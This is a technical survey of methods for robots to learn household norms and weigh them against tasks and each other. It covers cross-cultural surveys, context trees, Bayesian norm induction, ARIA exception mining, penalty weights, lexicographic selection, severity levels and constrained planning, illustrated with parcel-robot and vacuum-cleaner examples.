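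Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom, using the participants' answers as evidence. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the doorway and counted its observations there towards both rooms. Only 42% of participants thought that talking was permitted in the library, while all of them thought it was permitted in the boardroom. For talking in the library, the first agent's interval was [0.27, 0.64]. The second agent's was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes the actual rate of 0.42. Across the ten combinations of action and room with data, the first agent's interval contained the participants' actual rate of agreement in all ten, and the second agent's in only four. The extra evidence made the second agent more confident but not more accurate. These were single runs, and the agents learned from survey answers about what is permitted,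 which are easier to learn from than behaviour.

In *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues in the Carnegie Mellon group asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about robots directly. Each participant read 15 household scenarios in which norms conflict and, for each, rated two or three possible robot actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers varied details between participants, such as whether an emergency was a fire or a burst pipe. They published results for the six scenarios they considered most informative.

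| Situation | Robot's action | US mean | Chinese mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Say nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 |

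One sample thus made an exception to the knocking norm for emergencies, which the other sample, on average, did not quite accept. The type of emergency mattered more than the country, accounting for about 10% of the variation in ratings for going straight in, compared with about 4%. Participants favoured going straight in more for a fire than for a burst pipe.

The US participants were also ten years older on average than the Chinese participants and about evenly split by gender, while 64% of the Chinese participants were women. Some of the gaps between the countries may also reflect different factual beliefs rather than different norms. Li and colleagues suggest that people in Asia treat food allergies less seriously because allergies are less common there. If so, both groups could still agree that a robot should warn people of serious danger. Individual ratings also varied widely, with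 standard deviations of nearly 2 points for both bathroom options in both countries. A designer who programs the national average will therefore get the norm wrong for many households.

### From a scene to a set of active norms

A robot with a collection of such judgements still has to find the ones that fit its current situation. Krishnamoorthy developed the context tree to do this. It is a decision tree whose branches correspond to features of a scene. The robot starts at the root and checks one feature at a time, following the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives each norm a priority from 1 to 7. Norms above a threshold count as active, and the robot retrieves the module for that set of norms.

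A program builds the tree from the survey data, which describe each scenario by 11 features. At each branch, it picks the feature that minimizes the total squared difference between each rating and its group's average. Suppose participants gave "go straight in" a rating of 6 for a fire in the bathroom and for a fire in the bedroom, and a rating of 2 for each room without a fire. Dividing the four cases by danger leaves an error of zero, while dividing them by room leaves an error of 16, so the program divides by danger first. Danger was also the first feature in the tree from the real data. The next feature was location if there was danger and the robot's task otherwise.

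Each inner branch also stores a provisional set of norms, which the robot can use if it runs out of time or cannot observe the next feature. If the robot encounters something new, it substitutes the most similar thing from its stored scenarios, judging similarity by which features occur together in them. For example, a robot that has never encountered a guest cooking in the kitchen applies the norms for its owner cooking there. This may work for fire safety but not for privacy, since an owner may not want a guest to have the same access to the robot's information.

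Krishnamoorthy demonstrated the tree in household scenes built in the video game Minecraft. In the main scene, a robot is watching a kitchen when the stove catches fire and a child walks in. If the child approaches the fire, the robot leads the child out and then returns to extinguish it. If the child goes to the window, the robot extinguishes the fire first. Without a fire, the robot does nothing, even if the child approaches the stove. A parent might want it to react to a hot stove, but the robot can only respond to features that somebody put into the scene. The tree also did not come from data alone, because Krishnamoorthy told the learning program that the robot's task and location were the two most informative features.

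The speed test used random scenarios and compared the tree with a table that listed them. The tree needed orders of magnitude less memory and search time. This is roughly as expected, because searching a balanced tree with a million leaves takes about 20 checks, while searching a list can take a million. An indexed table would have come closer to the tree, because it can find an exact match almost at once. The test measured only memory and search time, not how often the tree activates the norms that people would choose for a new scene.

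### Searching for a formula that explains behaviour

Surveys cover only the situations that researchers think of. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead had a program search for an LTL formula that explains how agents behave, in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). The program receives a set of recorded trajectories and scores each candidate formula in two ways. One score is the formula's complexity, which should be low. The other is a difference between two violation costs, which they define as in their planning method:

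$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\pi^{o})-\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\pi^{rand})$$

Here $\pi^{o}$ is the observed behaviour and $\pi^{rand}$ is the behaviour of an agent that acts at random. A strongly negative difference means the observed agents comply much better than chance. Without the comparison to a random agent, a formula that is always true would get a perfect score.

Suppose the program watches visitors who always knock before they enter a bedroom, with these invented costs:

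| Candidate norm | Observed cost | Random cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never enter the bedroom | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Do not enter until you have knocked | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The knocking norm explains the behaviour best but is also the most complex. The program returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores. Here that means all three, and somebody has to choose among them. Kasenberg writes that this choice should yield only one norm and leaves learning a whole set of norms to future work.

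Three propositions and the operators described earlier can form about 450 million formulas with up to three layers of operators, including the knocking norm, although many of these formulas have the same meaning. Computing the violation cost of a single formula requires its automaton and product MDP, so a search program cannot try them all.

According to Kasenberg, the method found norms that explained the observed trajectories in several simple domains. But a formula can explain behaviour without being the norm that produced it. If everyone takes the short corridor to the kitchen because it is quicker, "always take the short corridor" will also score much better than random movement.

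### Inferring norms from sacrifices

A program can tell norms from convenience by comparing behaviour with what self-interest would produce, instead of with what chance would produce. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan do this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, using norm-augmented Markov games. A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents, each with its own reward. In the augmented version, each agent also assigns a probability to each possible norm and assumes that the others know the real norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own goals.

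The learner uses planning to calculate how valuable each action would be to another agent with and without a candidate norm. It assumes that agents choose an action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value, so good actions are likely but mistakes happen. It then updates its belief in norm $\nu$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

Suppose the parcel robot is new to the house and gives a 5% probability to a norm against entering the bedroom, with a violation cost of 10. It watches another robot go round. How much it learns depends on what the other robot gave up:

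| Value of crossing, value of going round | Chance of going round without the norm | Belief after 1 trip | After 10 trips | After 200 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 12 | 1.8% | 74% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 12, 12 | 50% | 9.5% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 12, 16 | 98.2% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 66% |

One trip is strong evidence of a norm if going round carries a penalty of 4 for the other robot, but almost no evidence if going round is the better route anyway. Even in the second case, the learner expects an occasional mistake if there is no norm, so after 200 trips without a mistake it concludes that the norm probably exists. A learner that watches for long enough can therefore infer a norm from a convenient habit.

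In their experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used a simulated world in which agents eat apples, own territory and share a river. Pollution slows apple growth. One norm banned agents from entering another agent's territory where there were apples, and another required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% dirty. One newcomer observed three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, of which five were in force.

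The learner found most of the five real norms within the 300 steps, while learners without a model of the world can need millions. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had found fewer of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it had accepted were real, so the learner became less selective as it observed more.

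Some of the false norms were weaker or stronger versions of a real one. Others described states that never occurred. For example, the cleaners kept the river so clean that nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving in that condition was forbidden. The newcomer also doubted a real norm, a farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The newcomer treated these failures as evidence that there was no obligation, so its average belief in the norm reached only 0.4.

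### Mining exceptions

Even a correct norm is incomplete without its exceptions. Alcaraz addresses this problem in his 2026 thesis after reviewing norm mining, which extracts norms from records of behaviour, messages or documents. Many of the programs he reviews treat an action as a possible norm once agents repeat it often enough. Learning by observation is safe, but a program can't observe violations of a prohibition that everyone obeys.

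His own algorithm, ARIA, takes a chosen action and a table of situations in which an agent did or did not take it. Each feature value, such as "the alarm is sounding", becomes an argument, and the action becomes the target argument. ARIA begins with the target alone and adds one attack between arguments at a time. It ranks the resulting graphs higher the fewer cases they predict wrongly, and breaks ties in favor of graphs with fewer attacks.

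Suppose a household's records show a robot normally staying out of a bedroom, going in when the alarm sounds, and staying out when the alarm is only a test. If "stay out" is the target and nothing attacks it, the program gives the wrong answer for the real alarm. If "alarm" attacks the target, the program gives the wrong answer for the test. If "test" also attacks "alarm", the program gets all three cases right, and the graph contains both the exception for alarms and the exception to that exception for tests. For a new situation, the program deletes the arguments that do not apply and checks whether the target survives the remaining attacks.

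Alcaraz tested ARIA on ordinary classification data and on choices about car accidents, but not on records of agents following norms. On six public datasets about subjects such as voting, wine and medical diagnosis, the basic version was right 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.5% for a standard classifier. The advantage comes entirely from the heart disease dataset. On the other five, the standard classifier averaged 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%, so the readable graphs reduced accuracy somewhat.

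The accident data came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. On 200 cases with five features, two versions of ARIA each reached 98.4% accuracy on the test cases but produced different graphs. In one case, both justified sparing two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally. The first explanation included the legal crossing and the equal number of children in the two groups, while the second included only the legal crossing, which no other argument in that graph could override. The same data can therefore support different exceptions, and a household might discover the difference only in a rare case that was missing from the records.

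### Habits mistaken for norms

All methods that learn from behaviour, including Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, face the objection that behaviour shows what people do, not what they ought to do. If everyone in a house leaves the kitchen light on overnight because the switch is awkward to reach, a robot could conclude that it must never turn the light off.

One reply is to look for behaviour shared by people who want different things. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) treats norms as influences shared by everyone in a social setting, acting alongside each person's own desires, so one person's habit counts for little. As with ethics shaping, this does not help with habits that everyone shares, and it can go wrong when the people being watched are also learning. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners observed and imitated one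 another and came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

Reactions to violations are better evidence. Someone may scold a visitor for waking the baby, but not for switching off the kitchen light. Savarimuthu and colleagues, whose work Alcaraz reviews, use sanctions to separate a society's norms from personal behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments but point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to comply. However, sanctions are rarest for the norms that people follow most reliably.

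A robot could also ask people what the norms are, though they may answer in their own interest. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a robot has witnessed an accident and an investigator wants its evidence. US participants rated "always tell the truth" 4.70 on average when the robot's owner was not responsible for the accident and 3.99 when the owner was. These ratings measure what people want from their robot but don't establish what it ought to do.

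Human behaviour is especially weak evidence of whom a norm applies to. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* examines how adults infer from evidence whether a norm applies to one group or to everyone. A household robot may have no members of the relevant group to observe. If it sees parents walk into a child's bedroom without knocking, it learns something about what parents may do, but perhaps nothing about whether a machine with a camera may do the same.

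No statistical method can show whether a common practice is justified, so somebody has to approve the norms a robot learns. This is practical when the norms are explicit. A household could read the newcomer's 13 accepted norms and cross out the nine false ones in a few minutes, but it could not do this with a table of action values. Krishnamoorthy planned a similar check for the context tree, in which people would tell the robot whether the norms it had inferred were appropriate.

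### Norms from documents and language models

Some norms are already written down. Norms Miner, one of the systems in Alcaraz's review, extracts norms from the bug reports of open-source software projects. It found 74% of the norms, and 73% of what it extracted were norms. Other systems work on contracts and legal texts, where words such as "must" and "may" make norms easier to find, but households rarely write down their rules so clearly.

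Language models could fill some of these gaps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could judge whether behaviour complies with a norm stated in plain language, translate documents into formal rules, or supply the initial probabilities for a system that then learns by watching people. They did not test any of these uses. In Yang and colleagues' road-crossing game, language models turned written norms into behaviour but did not supply the norms.

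Initial probabilities from a language model could reduce the problem with habits. Suppose a model gives the norm against entering the bedroom a probability of 0.1% for this house instead of 5%. After 200 trips on which going round was the better route anyway, the parcel robot's belief in the norm would be about 4% instead of 66%. That belief would still rise with further trips, so the robot would also need a better account of why people make so few mistakes.

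A survey like Li and colleagues' offers one way to check the probabilities. A language model that recommends going straight in during a bathroom emergency would match the average US answer and conflict with the average Chinese one. Individual ratings varied so much that matching either average would be weak evidence that the recommendation suits a particular household. A designer could have the model propose the norm and its likely exceptions, then ask the people who live there which ones apply.

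## Weighing norms against the task and against each other

After a household and a designer agree on the wording of the bedroom norm, they still have to decide how much it matters compared with the delivery and with other norms. One version of the parcel robot's trip shows how the methods for doing this differ. As in the earlier example, a robot that goes round accidentally slips through the open bedroom door on about 2% of trips. It can also stay at its starting point, where it gains and loses nothing.

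| Option | Task value | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bedroom | 16 | 1 |
| Go round | 12 | 0.02 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |

### Penalties added to the task reward

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues add the penalties for the active norms to the task reward, $R=R_0+B$, so one unit of penalty cancels one unit of reward. They concede that a designer could weight the reward and penalties differently, using domain knowledge or the agent's preferences. If the robot loses $w$ per violation, crossing is worth 16 − $w$ and going round is worth 12 − 0.02$w$. The robot crosses when $w$ is below about 4.1, goes round when $w$ is between 4.1 and 600, and stays at the start when $w$ is above 600.

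The middle range is wide, so the designer needs an accurate penalty only for unusual trips. When the blocked corridor makes the way round 15 steps long, the robot goes round only if $w$ is above 11.2. Penalties of 10 and 12 therefore produce the same behaviour on ordinary trips, and a designer who tests the robot only on those will not discover that the two differ when the corridor is blocked.

One way to set the penalty is to ask the household how many extra steps it would accept from the robot to keep the sleeper from waking. Each step reduces the robot's reward by 1, so "up to ten" means a penalty of 10. An enforcer who fines somebody else's robot must also divide the penalty by the probability of detecting a violation. If the enforcer notices one violation in five, the fine must be 50 for the average penalty per violation to be 10.

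The effect of a penalty chosen this way depends on the rest of the reward function. If the designer later triples the loss per step to save battery, the four extra steps of the longer route reduce the robot's reward by 12. That exceeds the penalty of 10, so the robot goes through the bedroom again, even though nobody considers disturbing the sleeper more acceptable than before.

### Priorities among norms

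When two norms conflict, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues keep the one with the higher priority and let the robot break the other. Suppose the duty to bring medicine to the bedside has priority 1 and the bedroom norm has priority 2. The module for both norms then contains no penalty for being in the bedroom, so the robot delivers the medicine but has no special reason to leave quickly afterwards. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, a suspended norm adds a penalty at every step, which gives the robot a reason to keep the visit short.

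Priorities require less information from the designer than weights do, since people can often say which of two norms matters more without saying by how much. But priorities don't determine whether a robot should accept a small chance of breaking the more important norm to avoid certainly breaking the less important one. They also don't determine how the norm that takes priority compares with the task, so the designer still has to choose a penalty for breaking it.

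Krishnamoorthy and colleagues say in a footnote that determining priorities at all is potentially problematic, because priorities may depend on context and culture. They planned experiments with people to learn which priorities suit which settings, and intended to drop the assumption that priorities are fixed.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* outlines an approach in which an agent compares norms by rank first and uses weights only to decide between norms of equal rank. The implemented method uses only weights, which its designers set far apart to approximate a ranking.

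### What the vacuum cleaner's weights imply

The simulated vacuum cleaner has four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not be damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. Waiting has a violation cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for damage, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass lies on the floor, and the person in the next room has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for one step has a violation cost of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up even though this damages the robot.

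These choices seem reasonable, but the weights also imply tradeoffs that the scenarios do not test. One step of damage counts as much as 200 steps with a dirty room, or a 0.5% chance of injuring somebody for one step. If the robot had to choose between certain damage and a 0.4% chance of such an injury, it would risk the injury, because 0.004 × 40,000 = 160 is less than 200.

Permanent violations bring in the discount factor, because suspending a norm of weight $w$ forever costs $w/(1-\gamma)$.

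| Discount factor γ | Damage at every step, forever | Injury for one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.995 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.999 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With γ at 0.99, the value used in the tests, the robot would accept permanent damage to itself rather than injure someone for a single step. With γ at 0.999, it would injure someone for a step to avoid permanent damage. The break-even point is 0.995, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals the ratio of the two weights, 200.

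The same ratio separates damage from cleaning, and here a published result depends on it. In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, although they may be on the phone, and then leave the glass where it is. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* gives the cost as

$$5\times 0.99\times 0.8+\frac{1}{1-0.99}=103.96$$

The first term is the penalty for interrupting a call that is still going on with probability 0.8, and the second is the penalty for a room that stays dirty forever. Vacuuming up the glass has a penalty of 200, so the robot gives the warning. An engineer could reverse this decision without changing any of the weights by setting γ to 0.999, which would raise the warning's penalty to about 1,004 and lead the robot to vacuum up the glass and damage itself instead.

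*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* discusses two alternatives to discounting. The robot could count violations only up to a fixed number of steps, which would make it similarly short-sighted. With these weights, it would let itself be damaged to prevent a one-step injury only if it counted fewer than 200 steps. It could instead minimise its average cost per step over an unlimited future. A temporary violation, such as a single injury, then averages out to zero, whereas a room that is dirty forever has an average cost of 1. A robot using this measure would injure somebody if that were the only way to keep the floor clean.

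An important norm's weight must exceed the sum of the lesser norms' weights divided by $1-\gamma$ if violating it for one step is to count as worse than violating all of them permanently. At γ = 0.99, the injury norm meets this condition because its weight exceeds (1 + 5 + 200)/0.01 = 20,600. The damage norm does not, because its weight of 200 is less than (1 + 5)/0.01 = 600. The condition only covers violations that are certain, so the robot would still accept almost a 50% chance of injuring someone for one step to avoid permanent damage.

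### Learning weights from demonstrations

Inverse norm conflict resolution estimates the weights from demonstrations of someone dealing with conflicting norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz give the program a list of norms in LTL and some recorded trajectories, and it searches for the weights under which a norm-following agent would behave most like the demonstrator.

Let $x$ be a state of the product MDP, and let $\mathrm{Viol}_w(x,a)$ be the lowest expected violation cost after action $a$ under the weights $w$. The program assumes that an agent with these weights would choose actions with probabilities

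$$\pi_w(a\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{Viol}_w(x,a)}$$

A large β makes the agent almost always choose the action with the lowest cost. The program compares these probabilities with the observed policy $\pi^{o}$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{o}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,D\big(\pi^{o}(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in ethics shaping. The program reduces this total by adjusting the weights in small steps. It keeps them non-negative and makes them add up to 1, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change any decision.

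The test used a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and its task is to spend as much time as possible in a good cell in the top-left corner. A bad cell lies between them. Moves succeed 80% of the time. Depending on the weights, the best policy is to go through the bad cell, through the centre, or along the right-hand side, or to give up on the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz generated ten episodes of ten steps for each case, using their own planning method as the demonstrator. They also gave the learner two false norms, to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one.

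| Demonstrated behaviour | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | Yes |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | Yes |
| Along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | Yes |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | Not in every state |

In the last case, the learner also gave a weight of 0.066 to avoiding the good cell, which the demonstrator had merely stopped pursuing. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error.

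In the first case, the learner gave the good cell twice the weight of the bad one, although the true weights were equal. This made no difference in the grid, where every bad-cell weight below about 1.82 times the good-cell weight leads to the same route, but it could matter elsewhere. Likewise, a person who goes round the bedroom shows only that her penalty for entering is more than 4, and a robot that estimated that penalty at 5 would enter as soon as the corridor was blocked. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect more varied demonstrations to narrow the estimates.

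The method also assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. If she takes an action even once in some state, the program treats it as permissible there, and it gives all permissible actions equal probability. If she knocks 99 times and enters without knocking once, from the same state, the program therefore gives each action a probability of one half.

Another problem is that the violation cost counts only how long somebody breaks a norm. A person might walk four extra steps to avoid entering the bedroom, but take her time leaving once she has had to go in, since the sleeper is awake by then. Her detour implies a weight of at least 4 per step, while her slow exit implies a much smaller one. No single weight fits both, so the program will infer a compromise that predicts at least one of these behaviors badly.

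The program needs a list of candidate norms, and its running time is exponential, like the planner's, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical on real systems. On the grid, it recovered useful weights from a demonstrator who fit its assumptions exactly, but it has no results with people.

### Severity levels

In *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (2016), Gasparini, Norman and colleagues object to measuring all violations on one numerical scale. If the penalty for disclosing a top-secret document is ten times the penalty for disclosing a secret one, a planner will treat disclosing ten secret documents as equal to disclosing one top-secret document. The person who chose the penalties may never have intended this.

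Their designer states only which norms are more serious than which others, where "more serious" means that one violation is worse than any number of violations of the lesser norm. A program turns this partial order into numbered severity levels for combinations of violations. With two norms, the levels run from no violation (1) through a secret disclosure (2) and a top-secret disclosure (3) to both (4). If $m$ is the highest level, a state at level $k$ has a reward of

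$$-\varepsilon^{\,m-k}$$

where ε stands for an unknown, very small quantity. A secret disclosure then costs ε² and a top-secret one ε. Ten secret disclosures cost 10ε², which is still less than ε. For the parcel robot, this would stop several trivial rules about the carpet from outweighing the rule against waking people.

The method is for teams whose members each see only part of their surroundings. In the test, simulated guards watch a restricted area of sea and have to intercept unauthorised boats before a deadline, under four norms. Tracking the norms' status enlarged the state space from 223 to 2,128 states with two guards and two boats, and from 781 to 28,360 with a third boat. Concentrating the computation on states likely to lead to severe violations cut computing time by about 30% in the larger cases, with no significant loss of quality. This shows that planners can use severity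 levels in small problems, but the simulation did not test whether people's judgements fall into such levels.

Probability also causes difficulties. If the chance of an event is an ordinary number, a one-in-a-million risk of disclosing a top-secret document outweighs the certain disclosure of a thousand secret documents, because ε/1,000,000 is larger than 1,000ε² once ε is small enough. Gasparini and colleagues set ε to 1/100,000 to report their results as ordinary numbers. At that value, the certain disclosure outweighs the one-in-a-million risk, and 100,000 secret disclosures equal one top-secret disclosure.

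Assigning norms to levels can also rank pairs of norms that the designer left unranked. Suppose a household considers waking a sleeper worse than scuffing the carpet, but doesn't compare either with letting the cat out. By the definitions, waking someone is at level 3, while scuffing the carpet and letting the cat out are both at level 2. The planner will therefore let the cat out any number of times to avoid waking someone, although the household never said that waking someone was worse.

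### Putting compliance first

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers add ethics to a learner as an additional reward, which makes the problem multi-objective reinforcement learning. A learner that keeps separate estimates for the task and the norms can compare them in ways that a single total does not allow.

The simplest rule is lexicographic selection. The robot first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest task value among them. Neufeld used a version of this rule, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. It treats all actions that reach a set level of compliance as equally compliant, so a threshold of zero violations gives the norms strict priority over the task. Strict priority needs no weight to balance violations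 against task value. The size of the penalty doesn't matter either, because doubling every penalty doubles the expected loss from each policy, and the same policy still has the smallest loss.

Under strict priority, the parcel robot in the table stays at the start, because 0 expected violations is less than 0.02. This would avoid an average of one accidental entry in fifty trips, but the household would never get another parcel.

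The weighted sum can give the same result. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, start from a task reward $R_0$ and two ethical rewards, $R_N$ for obeying norms and $R_E$ for praiseworthy actions. They combine them as

$$R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E)$$

A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on the ethical part of the reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that, if such a policy exists, then for some weight $w$, every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is ethical and does at least as well on the task as any other ethical policy. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), they choose the smallest weight that guarantees this, to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. An ordinary learning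 algorithm can then use the combined reward without any separate information about the norms.

For the parcel robot with −1 per violation and no reward for praiseworthy actions, the weight has to exceed 600, the point at which the robot stops delivering. If the chance of slipping were 0.1% instead of 2%, the weight would have to exceed 12,000. Rarer accidents require a larger weight because the guarantee requires the robot to give up its whole task for even the smallest reduction in violations. A weight calculated for one house may also fail in another. The designer could treat delivering a parcel as praiseworthy and give it an ethical reward of 0.1. Going round would then score 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, better than staying at the start. But the designer would then have decided by hand that a delivery is worth a tenth of a violation, and the method was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

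In this guarantee, an "ethical" policy is the best one available, so it may still break norms when the robot has no way to comply. The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, which a robot may not have learned yet. In Neufeld's Pac-Man tests, the weighted sum and the lexicographic method produced identical results, as expected from the theory, but without the filter both agents still ate some ghosts.

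In later work, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank several values by importance. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that they assume a complete ordering in which achievement, the agent's own objective, never comes first. So if the parcel contains urgently needed medicine, the designer must list the patient's health as a separate value to give it top priority.

### Tolerating small violations

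Alcaraz considers strict priority too strict for some applications and adds a margin, δ. His δ-lexicographic selection keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the best, then picks the one with the highest task value. In his example, an agent has three actions:

| Action | Violation value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under strict selection, the agent takes a. With δ at 0.3, it keeps a and c as candidates and takes c. A margin of 0.05 would be enough to make the parcel robot go round instead of staying at the start, and the robot still would not cross. A margin also helps while estimates are still changing. Without one, an agent could reject a good action because that action's estimate is 0.998 and another's is 0.999.

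In a simulated taxi world with a shortcut across the pavement, the strict agent avoided the shortcut, while an agent with a margin of 1 took it, committing one violation for a greater reward. The margin worked as intended, but this result does not show a designer how large to make it. An expert has to set the margin, δ, and Alcaraz's criticism of Neufeld's thresholds, that the choice may be somewhat arbitrary, also applies to δ.

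The margin applies to each decision separately. An agent with δ = 0.3 that faces ten choices like the one between a and c can take c every time and commit two violations on average. A designer who wants to limit violations per trip would have to add a running count of violations to the state.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. At 10%, the margin in his example is 0.1, so the agent goes back to choosing a. But if the agent gains a fourth action with 12 expected violations, the margin widens to 1.2 and the agent chooses b, whose violation value is −1. Adding a much worse action that the agent would never take makes it more willing to break the norms, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed margin.

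### Constraints on the policy

A designer can also treat norms as limits on which policies are acceptable. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, have a robot do its task as well as possible while it follows an ethical framework. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, state the problem as

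$$\max_{\pi}\;V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi)$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the task value of policy π, and the moral principle ρ is true of moral policies and false of immoral ones. The robot cannot buy its way out of ρ with a larger reward, and a designer can change the task without recalculating a weight.

Svegliato and colleagues offer versions of ρ for divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. Divine command theory is the easiest to specify. In *morality*, an npm library for the method, the designer passes in a list of forbidden states. They tested the approach in driving simulations and with experts in planning and robotics. These tests are suited to finding out whether developers can use the approach, but the experts are not the people who would have to live with the robot.

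A ban on entering certain states has the same problem with accidents as strict priority. If the bedroom is forbidden, the way round counts as immoral because of the 2% risk, so the robot stays at the start. If even the start carried some risk, no policy would satisfy ρ and the problem would have no solution, whereas lexicographic selection would still return the least bad policy.

The designer could instead limit expected violations to, say, 0.05 per trip. The robot can then go round, but it may also use the rest of an allowance that the household meant for accidents. If it can randomise, it does best by deliberately crossing the bedroom on about 3% of trips, which brings its expected violations to exactly 0.05.

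A limit on violations can nevertheless lead the robot to an option that no penalty weight would. Suppose the robot could creep along the bedroom wall, which is worth 13.5 and disturbs the sleeper half as much as crossing. A limit of 0.5 violations per trip allows this. With a penalty of $w$ per violation, creeping beats crossing only if $w$ is above 5, and beats going round only if $w$ is below about 3.1. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so the robot never creeps. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states the general rule that varying the weights finds only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the achievable averages.

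Averages can also conceal a difference that matters to the sleeper. A robot that crosses on half its trips and goes round on the others has an average task value of 14 and 0.51 expected violations, close to the figures for creeping. But one robot wakes the sleeper fully every other night, and the other causes a slight disturbance every night. If $G$ is the pair of totals for one trip and $u$ scores how acceptable they are, the designer has to decide between maximising

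$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

The first scores the average trip, and the second averages the scores of individual trips. They agree when $u$ is a weighted sum. They can differ when, for example, the household tolerates half a disturbance but considers the night ruined by anything more. As the 2026 paper points out, a graph of average reward against average violations cannot show which of the two an agent is pursuing. A designer who cares about individual nights therefore has to look at the results for each one.

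### Who should set the weights

In most of this work, the designer decides how to weigh the norms, and has to set the vacuum cleaner's weights, Alcaraz's margin and the lists of forbidden states before the robot starts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate their weight, but only after someone has defined the ethical rewards and put ethics above the task.

Few people would object to the vacuum cleaner's priorities, which are to avoid injury, then damage, then interruption, and then to clean, but the ratios between the weights are more contentious. One step of damage counts as much as 40 steps of interrupting somebody, which suits the owner, who pays for repairs, better than a guest on the phone. A manufacturer that has to honour a warranty might want to give damage even more weight.

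Asking people, as Krishnamoorthy and colleagues planned to do, is a better basis than a designer's intuition. But the answers in the group's later household survey varied so much that an average could only set starting values. In Alcaraz's architecture, stakeholders have a say in whether a norm applies, but not in the size of δ, which determines how far the robot may depart from a norm that applies.

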